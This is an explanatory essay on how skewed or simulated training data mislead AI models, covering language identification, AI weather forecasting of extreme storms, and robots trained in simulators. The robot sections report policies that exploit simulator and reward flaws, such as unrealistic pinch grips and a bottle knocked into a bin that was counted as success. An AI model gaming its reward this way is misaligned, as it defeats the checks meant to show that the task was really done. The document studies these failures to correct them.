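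Removing difficult cases from a test set raises a model's score without improving the model. If a model gets 95% of easy items and 50% of hard ones right, and a tenth of the items are hard, it scores 90.5%. If the test's creators delete the hard items because those items look messy or because the annotators disagreed, the model scores 95%, even though users will still give it hard items.

Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight language identifiers in *CommonLID*, and all eight did worse on real web text than on clean, professionally translated sentences. GlotLID, one of the best, scored 96.5 out of 100 on FLORES+, the set of translated sentences, but 68.6 on lines of web text labelled largely by native speakers. The two tests cover different languages, which may account for some of the difference.

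Of the 67,625 lines that more than one person labelled, 2,137 had conflicting labels. More than half of these conflicts were between kinds of Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian, where both labels could be reasonable. The researchers kept both labels, so a language identifier that gives one answer per line cannot get a perfect score.

Even this test is cleaner than the web. Its makers removed very short lines and used existing identification programs to find most of the text for people to label. Most pages that those programs could not recognise at all never reached the test, so the score of 68.6 is probably still too high.

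## Weather forecasting: learning from a reconstructed past with few extremes

Weather forecasters have too little data, whereas developers of language models have more text than they can use. Instruments leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured at any moment, so AI weather models learn from a record of past weather that is partly the output of another program. That record also contains few of the extreme storms and heatwaves that people most need warning of.

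A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to compute how each cell changes. An AI weather model learns this step from examples. FourCastNet, an early model from the chip company Nvidia, takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Running it 20 times, with each output used as the next input, gives a five-day forecast. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than leading physics models. AI models are also now more accurate than physics models on many standard measures.

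### A past that is partly computed

Training an AI weather model requires a value for every variable at every grid point and time step. Weather stations, balloons and satellites cannot supply all of these values, so a *reanalysis* fills the gaps. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

ECMWF (2020) describes reanalysis as a repeat of daily forecasting for dates in the past. A physics model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere and forecasts a few hours ahead. A program then corrects the forecast using observations from around that time, and the corrected state becomes the start of the next short forecast. For a single temperature, a simplified version of the correction is

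$$x_a = x_f + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_y^2}\,(y - x_f)$$

Here $x_f$ is the forecast, $y$ is the measurement, $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are their typical errors, and $x_a$ is the value that goes into the reanalysis. Suppose the model forecasts 12°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree reads 15°C. The fraction is 4/5, so the reanalysis records 14.4°C. With no thermometer there or nearby, it would record the model's 12°C unchanged. Real systems correct many variables together so that winds, pressures and temperatures remain physically consistent.

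The ERA5 reanalysis now provides hourly values back to 1940. According to *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, it uses the forecasting system that ECMWF ran in 2016, on a 31 km grid. Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* notes that ERA5's uncertainty estimates help users judge where observations dominate and where the values mostly reflect the forecasting model. An AI model usually trains on both kinds of value as if they were equally accurate.

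### Peak winds on a coarse grid

Most AI models use a version of ERA5 with grid points about 28 km apart. The strongest winds in an intense cyclone typically blow about 35 km from its centre, so data this coarse have little chance of capturing the true maximum, as *Using historical tropical cyclone climate datasets to examine wind speed recurrence* points out. If half of a grid cell has winds of 70 metres per second and the other half has 40, the cell's average is 55. Compact, intense storms are also hard to simulate in a physics model with cells this large. Baker, Vannière and Vidale (2024), in *On the Realism of Tropical Cyclone Intensification in Global Storm‐Resolving Climate Models*, compared grids from 28 km down to 2.8 km and found more realistic peak intensities at about 5 km than at coarser spacings.

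Experts also compile a "best track" for each cyclone from the available observations. *Unveiling the global influence of tropical cyclones on extreme waves* reports that maximum cyclone winds in ERA5 are 37% lower overall than in best-track data. A storm with winds of 60 metres per second would then appear in ERA5 with winds of about 38, dropping from Category 4 to Category 1 on the five-step hurricane scale.

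A model could therefore reproduce ERA5 perfectly and still forecast far too little wind for a coastal town. Testing it on later years of ERA5 would not reveal the error, because ERA5's wind speeds are too low in those years too.

Further training on sharper data has not removed the problem. Google trained two newer models, GenCast and FGN, first on ERA5 and then on the analyses that ECMWF uses to start its high-resolution forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on cyclones from 2025. Their winds were still weaker than those in the sharper analyses, and closer to ERA5's. This suggests that the training on ERA5 had a lasting effect, although the comparison cannot prove it.

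### Why squared error smooths out storms

Many AI weather models learn by reducing the *squared error*, the difference between the forecast and the actual value multiplied by itself. Suppose a cyclone will either hit an island tomorrow, with winds of 50 metres per second, or miss it, leaving winds of 10. The two outcomes are equally likely, and nothing in today's data shows which will happen. If the model must give a single wind speed $f$, its expected squared error is

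$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f-10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f-50)^2 = (f-30)^2 + 400$$

The best forecast by this measure is 30 metres per second, a wind speed that will not occur. Its expected error is 400, compared with 800 for a forecast of either 10 or 50. Hurricane strength begins at about 33 metres per second, so an official who saw only this forecast would not expect a hurricane, even though the chance of one is 50%.

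Squared error also discourages a model from forecasting a sharp storm when its position is uncertain. Suppose the cyclone hits one of two neighbouring islands, so that the wind speed is 50 on one and 10 on the other. A model that forecasts the right speeds but swaps the islands is wrong by 40 on both, which meteorologists call the *double penalty*, and its total squared error is 3,200. A model that misses the storm and forecasts 10 for both islands has a total squared error of 1,600.

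The range of possible outcomes widens further into the future, so longer forecasts are usually smoothed more. This is an objective gap, and more data of the same kind would not close it, because 30 is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error.

### Records that were not in the training data

Even with accurate data and a better objective, a model may have to forecast weather more extreme than any in its training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI and physics models forecast such events. The AI models are GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from Fudan University, and the physics model is HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution model.

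For each grid cell on land outside Antarctica, and for each calendar month, the researchers found the most extreme value in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. For heat, the record at place $s$ in month $m$ is

$$r_{s,m} = \max_{t \in m,\; 1979\text{–}2017} x_{s,t}$$

where $x_{s,t}$ is the temperature at time $t$. Any higher temperature there in the same month of 2020 counted as a heat record, so an unusually mild January day could qualify. They defined cold and wind records in the same way and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

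One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for days, so these records are not separate events. Checking the 244,450 land cells twice a day gives about 179 million temperatures for the year, and only about one in 1,100 is a heat record. A model's overall score would barely change if it forecast all the records badly.

On all the 2020 data, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between making a forecast and the moment it describes), while Pangu-Weather did not. All three beat HRES on wind at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three AI models at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

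The AI models generally forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and they predicted too few records. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the previous record. A hard ceiling at a record of 40°C would make forecasts 1 degree too low for a 41°C day and 5 degrees too low for a 45°C day. HRES's errors grew much less, which Zhang and colleagues think is probably because its equations apply at any temperature.

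In the main comparison, the researchers evaluated the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own analyses, which might have favoured one side. They therefore repeated the comparison with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for daily forecasting, and evaluated every model against ECMWF's analyses. HRES still forecast record-breaking weather more accurately.

### The forecaster's dilemma

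Selecting test cases by what happened can reward a bad forecaster. Someone who predicted record heat every day would look excellent if tested only on record-breaking days, because the test would leave out her false alarms. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, because a forecaster who knows that people will judge her only on disasters has a reason to exaggerate.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether HRES had done better by constantly predicting extremes. This seems unlikely, because its errors on all the data were similar in size to those of the AI models. When they adjusted HRES and GraphCast to catch the same share of actual records, a larger share of HRES's warnings were correct. Finally, they selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, using only those in which both HRES and the daily-forecasting version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate,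 though on far fewer cases.

The three AI models in the main test each give a single forecast, while newer models such as GenCast and FGN produce many possible forecasts. Zhang and colleagues did not test these newer models, but expect them to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they also learn from ERA5.

Chalumeau and colleagues tested the two AI models on cyclones, with more encouraging results. They compared each model's spread of predicted positions with the storm's actual path. For roughly 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN gave the actual path a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble of about 50 physics-based forecasts did. Both AI models also outperformed the ensemble by a larger margin around cyclones than across the globe.

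These findings are compatible because a dangerous storm can still resemble the training data. A cyclone's path depends largely on winds across a wide area, which are often ordinary even when the storm is unusual. When the path is unusual, AI models can lose their advantage. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics models overall, but did worse than they did on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

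### Removing the strongest cyclones

Record-breaking weather differs from ordinary weather in many ways, so a model's errors on it cannot show exactly why the model fails. In a 2025 study, Sun and colleagues controlled which weather FourCastNet was trained on by altering the ERA5 dataset. In one version, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data. To check whether the smaller amount of data could explain the results, they made another version of the same size that kept all the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each version.

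They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals, which they treated as Category 5. Models trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Without such training, the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the researchers started the forecast from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in training, the model predicted that it would weaken. These errors are dangerous because the forecast shows a moderate storm, with no sign that anything is wrong.

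The altered training hardly affected scores for global weather, for weaker cyclones or for the paths of the strong ones. A developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the failure, just as one who looked only at KataGo's win rate against copies of itself would have missed its trouble with rings of stones.

The researchers trained two more versions of the model, one without strong cyclones from the western Pacific and the other without those from the North Atlantic. Both still forecast that storms in the ocean whose strong cyclones were removed would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of a model trained on all the data. The models had apparently applied what they learned from strong cyclones in one ocean to another. Every version's training data also included storms outside the tropics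 with equally low pressure, but these did not help, probably because they draw their energy from a different process.

FourCastNet took little enough compute to train 25 times, but it is older than the leading models. Sun and colleagues predict similar limits in other models that learn in the same way, but these have not been confirmed.

### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. Five days ahead, two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, both predicted more than 50 mm, although the highest value for that area in their training data was 33 mm.

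*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) considers two explanations. The models might have extended a pattern from Dubai's weaker storms (*extrapolation*), or they might have learned from similar storms elsewhere with equally heavy or heavier rain (*translocation*). The training data contained many such storms across the Northern Hemisphere.

To find out, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped rainfall in similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm in 12 hours. They left Dubai's data unchanged. The new model's rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm fell to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

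The result is good evidence that rainfall in other places affects GraphCast's forecasts for Dubai, but weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate. The heavy storms stayed in the training data with false rainfall figures, which may have taught the model that such storms never produce more than about 30 mm. In the cyclone experiment, the strong storms were removed instead.

Training on heavier rain did not always prevent low forecasts either. For five storms in the test years that each brought more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Smoothing probably explains part of this. FuXi, whose training put more weight on long forecasts, predicted only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Both forecasts were for the same storm, so its rarity alone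 cannot explain why the earlier one was so low.

ECMWF's physics model also forecast the Dubai storm accurately, so the storm is not a case of AI succeeding where physics failed. Translocation also doesn't ensure good forecasts of the records that Zhang and colleagues studied. They defined records separately for each place, so many probably had precedents elsewhere, yet the AI models still did worse. A temperature that breaks a record in Siberia may be ordinary in Spain, but the weather that produces it may be quite different in the two places.

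### Adding measured storms and a better score

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that addresses both the understated winds and the smoothing. Google DeepMind developed the model, WeatherNext Cyclones, with forecasters from the US National Hurricane Center and others. It is trained on ERA5, ECMWF's newer analyses and a curated database of nearly 5,000 cyclones over 45 years. The database takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes for the global data.

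To combine the two, the researchers convert each storm's record into extra maps on the same 28 km grid. One map marks cyclone centres. Others assign the storm's measured properties, such as maximum wind speed, to every point within 120 km of the centre, and the researchers exclude the rest of these maps from training. The model can therefore learn to forecast a maximum wind speed of 70 metres per second for a storm even if no grid cell in the ordinary wind data exceeds 45. As with Optum's algorithm, much of the improvement came from giving the model a better label.

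The researchers also replaced squared error with the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which judges a whole distribution of forecasts:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|$$

Here $y$ is what happened, $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, and lower is better. In the island example, a forecast that gives equal chances to 10 and 50 is off by 20 on average, whichever wind occurs. Two draws from it also differ by 20 on average, and half of that is subtracted, so it scores 20 − 10 = 10. A forecast of exactly 30 scores 20. The model therefore scores better by keeping both possibilities than by averaging them. It typically produces 50 forecasts, some of which can show the storm hitting the island and others missing it.

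For storms from 2023 and 2024, the average position from these forecasts was off by 230 km five days ahead, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble, the leading physics system for this task, and 335 km for GenCast. ECMWF's ensemble was off by 230 km at about 3.75 days, so the new model gives roughly 30 hours' more warning at the same accuracy.

The researchers compared the new model's wind strength forecasts with those of HAFS, a US physics model that specialises in cyclones and uses a much finer grid. Three days ahead, the new model's average error was 3.75 knots (about 2 metres per second) smaller, an improvement as large as physics models made in the previous decade. Its error was lower at every lead time, but the difference was statistically significant only between half a day and 3.25 days. The model also improved warnings of *rapid intensification*, a rise of at least 30 knots in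 24 hours. Correct warnings made up 0.5 of the total of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms, compared with just under 0.3 for the other leading models.

This success shows that coarse data contain more information about a storm's strength than the winds in them suggest. Physics models are still useful. The National Hurricane Center averages several models to forecast intensity, and at long lead times this average beat WeatherNext Cyclones. Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the average reduced its intensity errors by about 6%, and adding it to a similar average for storm tracks reduced track errors by about 28%.

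Alet and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. The results are strong evidence against that view for the kinds of cyclones that occur in a typical year. But the test covered the storms that formed between 2023 and 2025, and before each test year the researchers retrained the model on all earlier data, which included many Category 5 storms. They did not separately test storms stronger than any in the training data. A direct test would be to retrain the model after removing the strongest cyclones from both the global data and the storm database, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet.

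Another possible remedy is to simulate the missing extremes. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their weather model, the altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They produced similar results from four other hurricanes and suggest using such storms as training data. But nobody has observed these storms, so an AI model trained on them would also learn any mistakes in the weather model that generated them.

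## Robots trained in simulators: how errors in the simulator are exploited

A robot that practises in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, whereas a weather model trained on simulated storms can only copy them. Training searches for the actions that earn the most reward, so if the simulator wrongly lets two fingertips hold a heavy box, the robot may well learn that grip.

Engineers accept the risk because modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and a simulated fall breaks nothing.

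### The reality gap and the performance gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *reality gap*, which is the difference between the simulator and the part of the world it represents, from the *performance gap*, which is the difference between how well the same policy does in the simulator and in the world.

The reality gap has two main parts, one for how things move and one for what the sensors report:

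$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big], \qquad G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

$T$ gives the probability of each next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $O$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in state $s$. $D$ is some measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Both averages run over situations that come up in the real world, so a simulator's errors about ice add nothing to the dynamics gap if the robot never leaves a warehouse.

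For a policy $\pi$, the performance gap is

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. If a robot stacks 90% of its boxes correctly in the simulator and 70% in the warehouse, the performance gap is 20 points. This is the world gap of the earlier cases, because the score is the same in both places. A robot that drops every box in both places has a performance gap of zero, so a small gap is only good news if the robot also works.

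A simulator can be useful without being accurate everywhere. Aljalbout and colleagues consider the performance gap more important in practice. They cite experiments in which a model that was accurate mainly in high-reward situations gave better control than one trained to be equally accurate everywhere.

### What simulators get wrong

Contact is among the hardest things to simulate. When a real finger presses on a cup, the fingertip deforms, and the friction changes with how fast the surfaces slide. To save computing time, most simulators treat both objects as rigid, let them touch at a few points and apply a simplified friction rule. A robot that learned to grip under that rule may let real cups slip.

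Some errors are much more basic. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited seven simulated benchmarks for robot arms and found a hammer that weighed 1 gram, where a real one weighs about 600 grams. When they corrected the masses in that task, one model's success rate fell from 79% to 27%.

A simulated motor usually delivers exactly the force the policy commands, with no delay. A real motor lags, its gears have some slack, and it weakens as the battery's voltage drops. Messages inside a real robot can also arrive late or get lost, and the timing of commands can differ from the simulator's. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025) describes a program that uses a moving window of time steps to predict whether a wrench will fit onto a nut. The program could not be used directly on the real robot, because the same motion took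 half as many steps there as in the simulator.

Simulators can also misrepresent sensors. Real depth cameras often miss parts of shiny objects, and their errors depend on distance and surface, but many simulators only add random noise of a fixed size.

Simulated people are cruder still. They typically follow set paths and have a few basic reactions to the robot, which a policy can learn to take advantage of. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a delivery robot has no reason to learn to slow down. (Developers of chatbots face a similar problem when language models play the customers.)

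### When the simulator miscounts success

A simulator also needs a test for whether the robot succeeded, and that test can be wrong even if the physics is right. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length review from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a robot that pushes a part into a hole. The simulator counts a success because the part has reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. More realistic friction would not close this objective gap, because the error is in the test for success.

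Chen and colleagues found such errors by investigating why faster versions of a robot's control model scored higher than the original on some benchmarks. These versions are faster because they approximate the original's calculations, which should not make the robot any better at its task.

In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. A faster version of the model knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the region that the program counted as the bin. Chen and colleagues added a check that the gripper was above the bin shortly before the bottle fell. With this check, the original model still scored 24%, while the three faster versions, which had scored between 26% and 28%, dropped to 22%.

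The tests also marked some successes as failures. A robot told to put a shoe on a mat was marked as failing if the toe pointed right, although the instruction did not mention the toe. Accepting either direction raised the original model's score from 65% to 74% and moved it from last place to first. Across the seven benchmarks, the audit found 22 bugs and four design weaknesses.

### Why the best simulated score is too high

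Choosing the policy with the best simulated score introduces another error, even when the success test is right and the simulator favours no particular policy. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call this error *simulation optimisation bias* in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*.

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true performance and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its score in an imperfect simulator. Assume that the errors cancel out on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[\hat{J}(\pi)] = J(\pi)$ for every policy. The highest score in the simulator is at least as high as the score of any one policy:

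$$\max_{\pi'} \hat{J}(\pi') \;\ge\; \hat{J}(\pi)$$

Averaging both sides over the errors gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_{\pi'} \hat{J}(\pi')] \ge J(\pi)$. This holds whichever policy we put on the right, including the one that is truly best, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi} \hat{J}(\pi)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi} J(\pi)$$

The difference between the two sides is the bias, and it is never negative.

When a developer picks the policy that scores best in a simulator, its success rate can drop substantially on the real robot. Suppose 100 policies all succeed 70% of the time on the real robot, and the simulator's error for each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the best-scoring policy will appear to succeed about 82.5% of the time. Its success rate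 will then fall by about 12.5 points on the real robot.

Muratore and colleagues reduce the bias by scoring each policy in several versions of the simulator, each with randomly drawn masses, friction and delays. They prove that the expected best score falls or stays the same as the number of versions grows. With four times as many independent versions, the errors in the example would halve to 2.5 points, and the best apparent score would be about 76.3%.

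In real training, the bias can be smaller than in the example because similar policies tend to share the same errors, or larger because training can compare far more than 100 policies. More seriously, errors do not always cancel out. If every version of the simulator makes surfaces too grippy, policies that rely on grip will look better than they are in all of them, and averaging will not correct this.

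*Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, describes robot-hand policies that learned to exploit unrealistic friction in the simulator by holding objects in precarious two-finger pinches, which fail on a real hand. In response, the team turned the simulated hand palm up and dropped objects into it, which favours grips that wrap around the object.

*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports that, across several assembly tasks, policies transferred better if they grasped a part cleanly and inserted it directly than if they exploited simulated contact. In a task with a nut and a bolt, the policy repeatedly dropped the nut onto the bolt and flipped it over. The researchers suspect this happened because the reward accepted only one side of the nut as the top, even though both sides were the same.

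### Small errors in long tasks

The length of a task greatly affects how much damage a simulator's errors can do. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, consider a developer who finds the best policy for a simulator and uses it in the real world. Compared with the policy that is truly best there, the developer loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\lVert e \rVert_\infty$$

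Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1, and each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. $R$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty in a single step, so rewards range from $-R$ to $R$. The last term is the simulator's error, which is the largest total, over all states and actions, of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next state. If a simulated gripper keeps hold of a cup with probability 99% and a real one with 98.5%, the differences are 0.005 for holding and 0.005 for dropping, which total 0.01.

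Suppose this is the simulator's largest error and that $R$ is 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the bound is 1.8. Total reward can range from −10 to 10, so the largest possible loss is 20, and the bound rules out most of the losses up to that size. With the same simulator error but $\gamma$ at 0.99, the bound is 198. Total reward can now range from −100 to 100, so the largest possible loss is 200, and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

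The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter, here 10 or 100. It is squared because the simulator can be wrong at each of those steps, and each error can affect the reward for about that many steps afterwards. The factor of 2 is there because the simulated score may be too high for the policy that does best in the simulator and too low for the one that is best in the real world.

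The bound describes the worst case, and how close a robot comes to it depends largely on whether it can recover from a mistake. For example, suppose a robot carrying a tray has a 0.1% chance of dropping it at each step. If it cannot pick the tray up, it will lose about 4.9 steps of useful work in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. If it can pick the tray up within five steps, it will lose only about 0.5 steps in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one.

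Errors also accumulate when a task has several stages. *Play2Perfect* (2026) trained a robot hand in simulation and then had it assemble a real beam in two steps. The first step worked in 16 of 20 attempts. The second worked in 12 of those 16, so the robot completed the assembly in 60% of attempts.

Chow and colleagues suggest subtracting from each reward a penalty of $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ times the simulator's error at that point, and keeping the existing policy unless the new one still beats it. This guarantees that the new policy is no worse than the old one in the real world, provided the developer knows how wrong the simulator can be. But the penalty grows as tasks get longer. In the example, it rises from 0.09 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 to 0.99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, which nearly cancels the largest possible reward.

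### Measuring the real robot

The most direct remedy is to measure the real system and correct the simulator. Sometimes this takes little work. In another task that Chen and colleagues examined, a robot had to place a small fan. Once the fan was given a realistic weight, the original model succeeded 38% of the time. After further training on 100 demonstrations with that weight, it succeeded 53% of the time. However, both tests took place in the simulator.

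Motors and touch take more work to simulate. ByteDance's robot hand has 12 motors and no sensors for the force at its joints, so the team measured how the current in each motor related to the force it produced. They also modelled how a motor weakens at high speed and simulated 120 touch sensors on each fingertip. The resulting policies could hold an object with a force chosen by the user and turn a cube in the hand, with no further training on the real hand. The team also varied the motors' properties at random during training, so the result does not show how much the measurements contributed.

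Another approach is to learn a correction for the simulator's errors. *Physical AI* describes a method called ASAP, in which engineers ran a policy on a real humanoid robot and recorded its movements. They then trained a network to adjust each action inside the simulator so that the simulated robot moved like the real one, and retrained the policy in the corrected simulator. The robot followed fast whole-body movements more accurately than it did with ordinary measurement or randomisation.

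Measurements help only if they cover the conditions that matter for the task. Slow movements through empty air reveal little about a motor's limits, and a grip that never slips reveals little about friction. A learned correction can also compensate for the wrong thing, such as a badly calibrated sensor, and then fail at a different speed or load. Some errors can't be fixed by adjusting settings like friction or mass, because the simulator leaves out part of the robot, such as a cable that twists as the arm turns.

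Data from a robot already at work also leave out the results of actions it never takes. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for a shop that uses a simulator to decide how much to order. If the shop sells out, it doesn't learn how much more customers would have bought. Similarly, a robot that always grips hard collects no data on gentle grips. The remedy is to try other actions on purpose, but each trial sacrifices some performance and brings no benefit if conditions have not changed.

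Robots also wear out, so a simulator that was accurate at first may become inaccurate. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, object that measurement and randomisation both assume that engineers can close the gap between simulator and reality before the robot starts work. They argue that a system that still receives a reward signal in use should never stop learning. This has its own risk, because the robot's policy will keep changing after engineers have tested it. Engineers at the taxi company Lyft, one of the paper's own examples, wrote that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself.

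### Randomising the simulator

Engineers can also train a policy that works despite errors they cannot measure. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws new settings $\xi$, such as masses, friction, delays and lighting, again and again during training. The aim is then to find the policy with the best average performance across all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big]$$

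A grip that works at only one level of friction will score badly, so training favours grips that work across a range. If conditions on the real robot fall within that range, the policy should work there too.

Training on too few versions of the simulator brings back the optimisation bias. Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person inside wants to fly as low as possible but does not know which planet it is. If most of the practice shots come from Mars, the best spring setting for those shots will suit Mars too well. Their algorithm therefore estimates how much better another policy could do on newly drawn versions of the simulator, and stops training once that estimate is small. Policies trained this way balanced a real ball on a plate and a real pole on a cart without any practice on the real machines.

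The best-known experiment is OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 2019. The simulator widened the range of each setting whenever the policy could handle the current range. *Physical AI* reports that the real hand completed 6 of 10 attempts on cubes that needed 15 face turns and 2 of 10 on the hardest cubes, which needed 26. These results required months of large-scale training, a cube with sensors inside it, and a conventional program to work out which faces to turn.

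Wide randomisation ranges also reduce performance. A robot that must be ready for both ice and carpet may shuffle across the carpet, and *Physical AI* warns that overly broad ranges make policies cautious without fixing the failures seen in use. Randomisation varies only what the simulator contains, so it cannot prepare a robot for the twisting cable either.

### Mixing real and simulated practice

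For tasks that depend on vision and touch, engineers often train on simulated and real examples together. In one study that *Physical AI* cites, adding simulated examples improved the performance of real robots by 38% on average, and it still helped when the researchers had 400 real demonstrations.

In a more controlled study, a robot used camera images to push an object across a table. Simulated data raised its success rate by a factor of two to seven when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the researchers also collected more real data. Making the simulated physics more accurate helped more than making the images more realistic.

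The main drawback is the robot time required, because a person usually has to guide the arm through each demonstration and then reset the table. *SPARR* (2026) tries to use that time only where the simulator fails. It reports that assembly policies trained in simulation typically succeed up to about 80% of the time on real robots. It keeps such a policy and trains a second one on the real robot only to correct the first one's movements.

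### Correcting simulated scores with real trials

A developer who cannot fix the simulator can still estimate how wrong its scores are. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number $n$ of tests both on the robot and in the simulator, and a larger number $N$ in the simulator alone. Their simplest estimate of real performance is

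$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

where $f$ is a simulated score and $Y$ a real one. Say a robot averages 80% across 700 simulated objects. On 60 objects that the developer tests both ways, it averages 78% in the simulator and 63% in reality. The correction is −15 points, and the estimate is 65%. It is right on average however biased the simulator is, as long as the 60 objects are a random sample of the kind the robot will meet. The simulator's quality affects only how precise the estimate is.

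The researchers tested the method on a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to handle about 120 other objects, most of them toy food and kitchen items. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more in simulation, the range of plausible values for the robot's average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching this precision with real tests alone would have taken over 25% more of them.

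That is a modest saving given the effort of making a 3D model of every object. In another test with a different policy, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulator saved nothing. The robot handled most objects well from the starting positions used, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained.

The real trials used to report a policy's score must also be separate from those used to choose it. If a developer uses 60 trials to choose the best of 100 policies and then reports the winner's score on those same trials, that score has the same optimisation bias, even though it was measured on a real robot.

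### Where transfer works and where it is still poor

Legged robots are the clearest success. According to *Physical AI*, walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots with no further training. Their training typically combines two of the remedies, using a model of the motors learned from real data and randomly varying the simulated physics. Aljalbout and colleagues report that drone-racing policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions. The engineers of those drones also measured the real aircraft and randomised the simulator, and in related work a neural network learned the aerodynamic forces that the physics equations left out.

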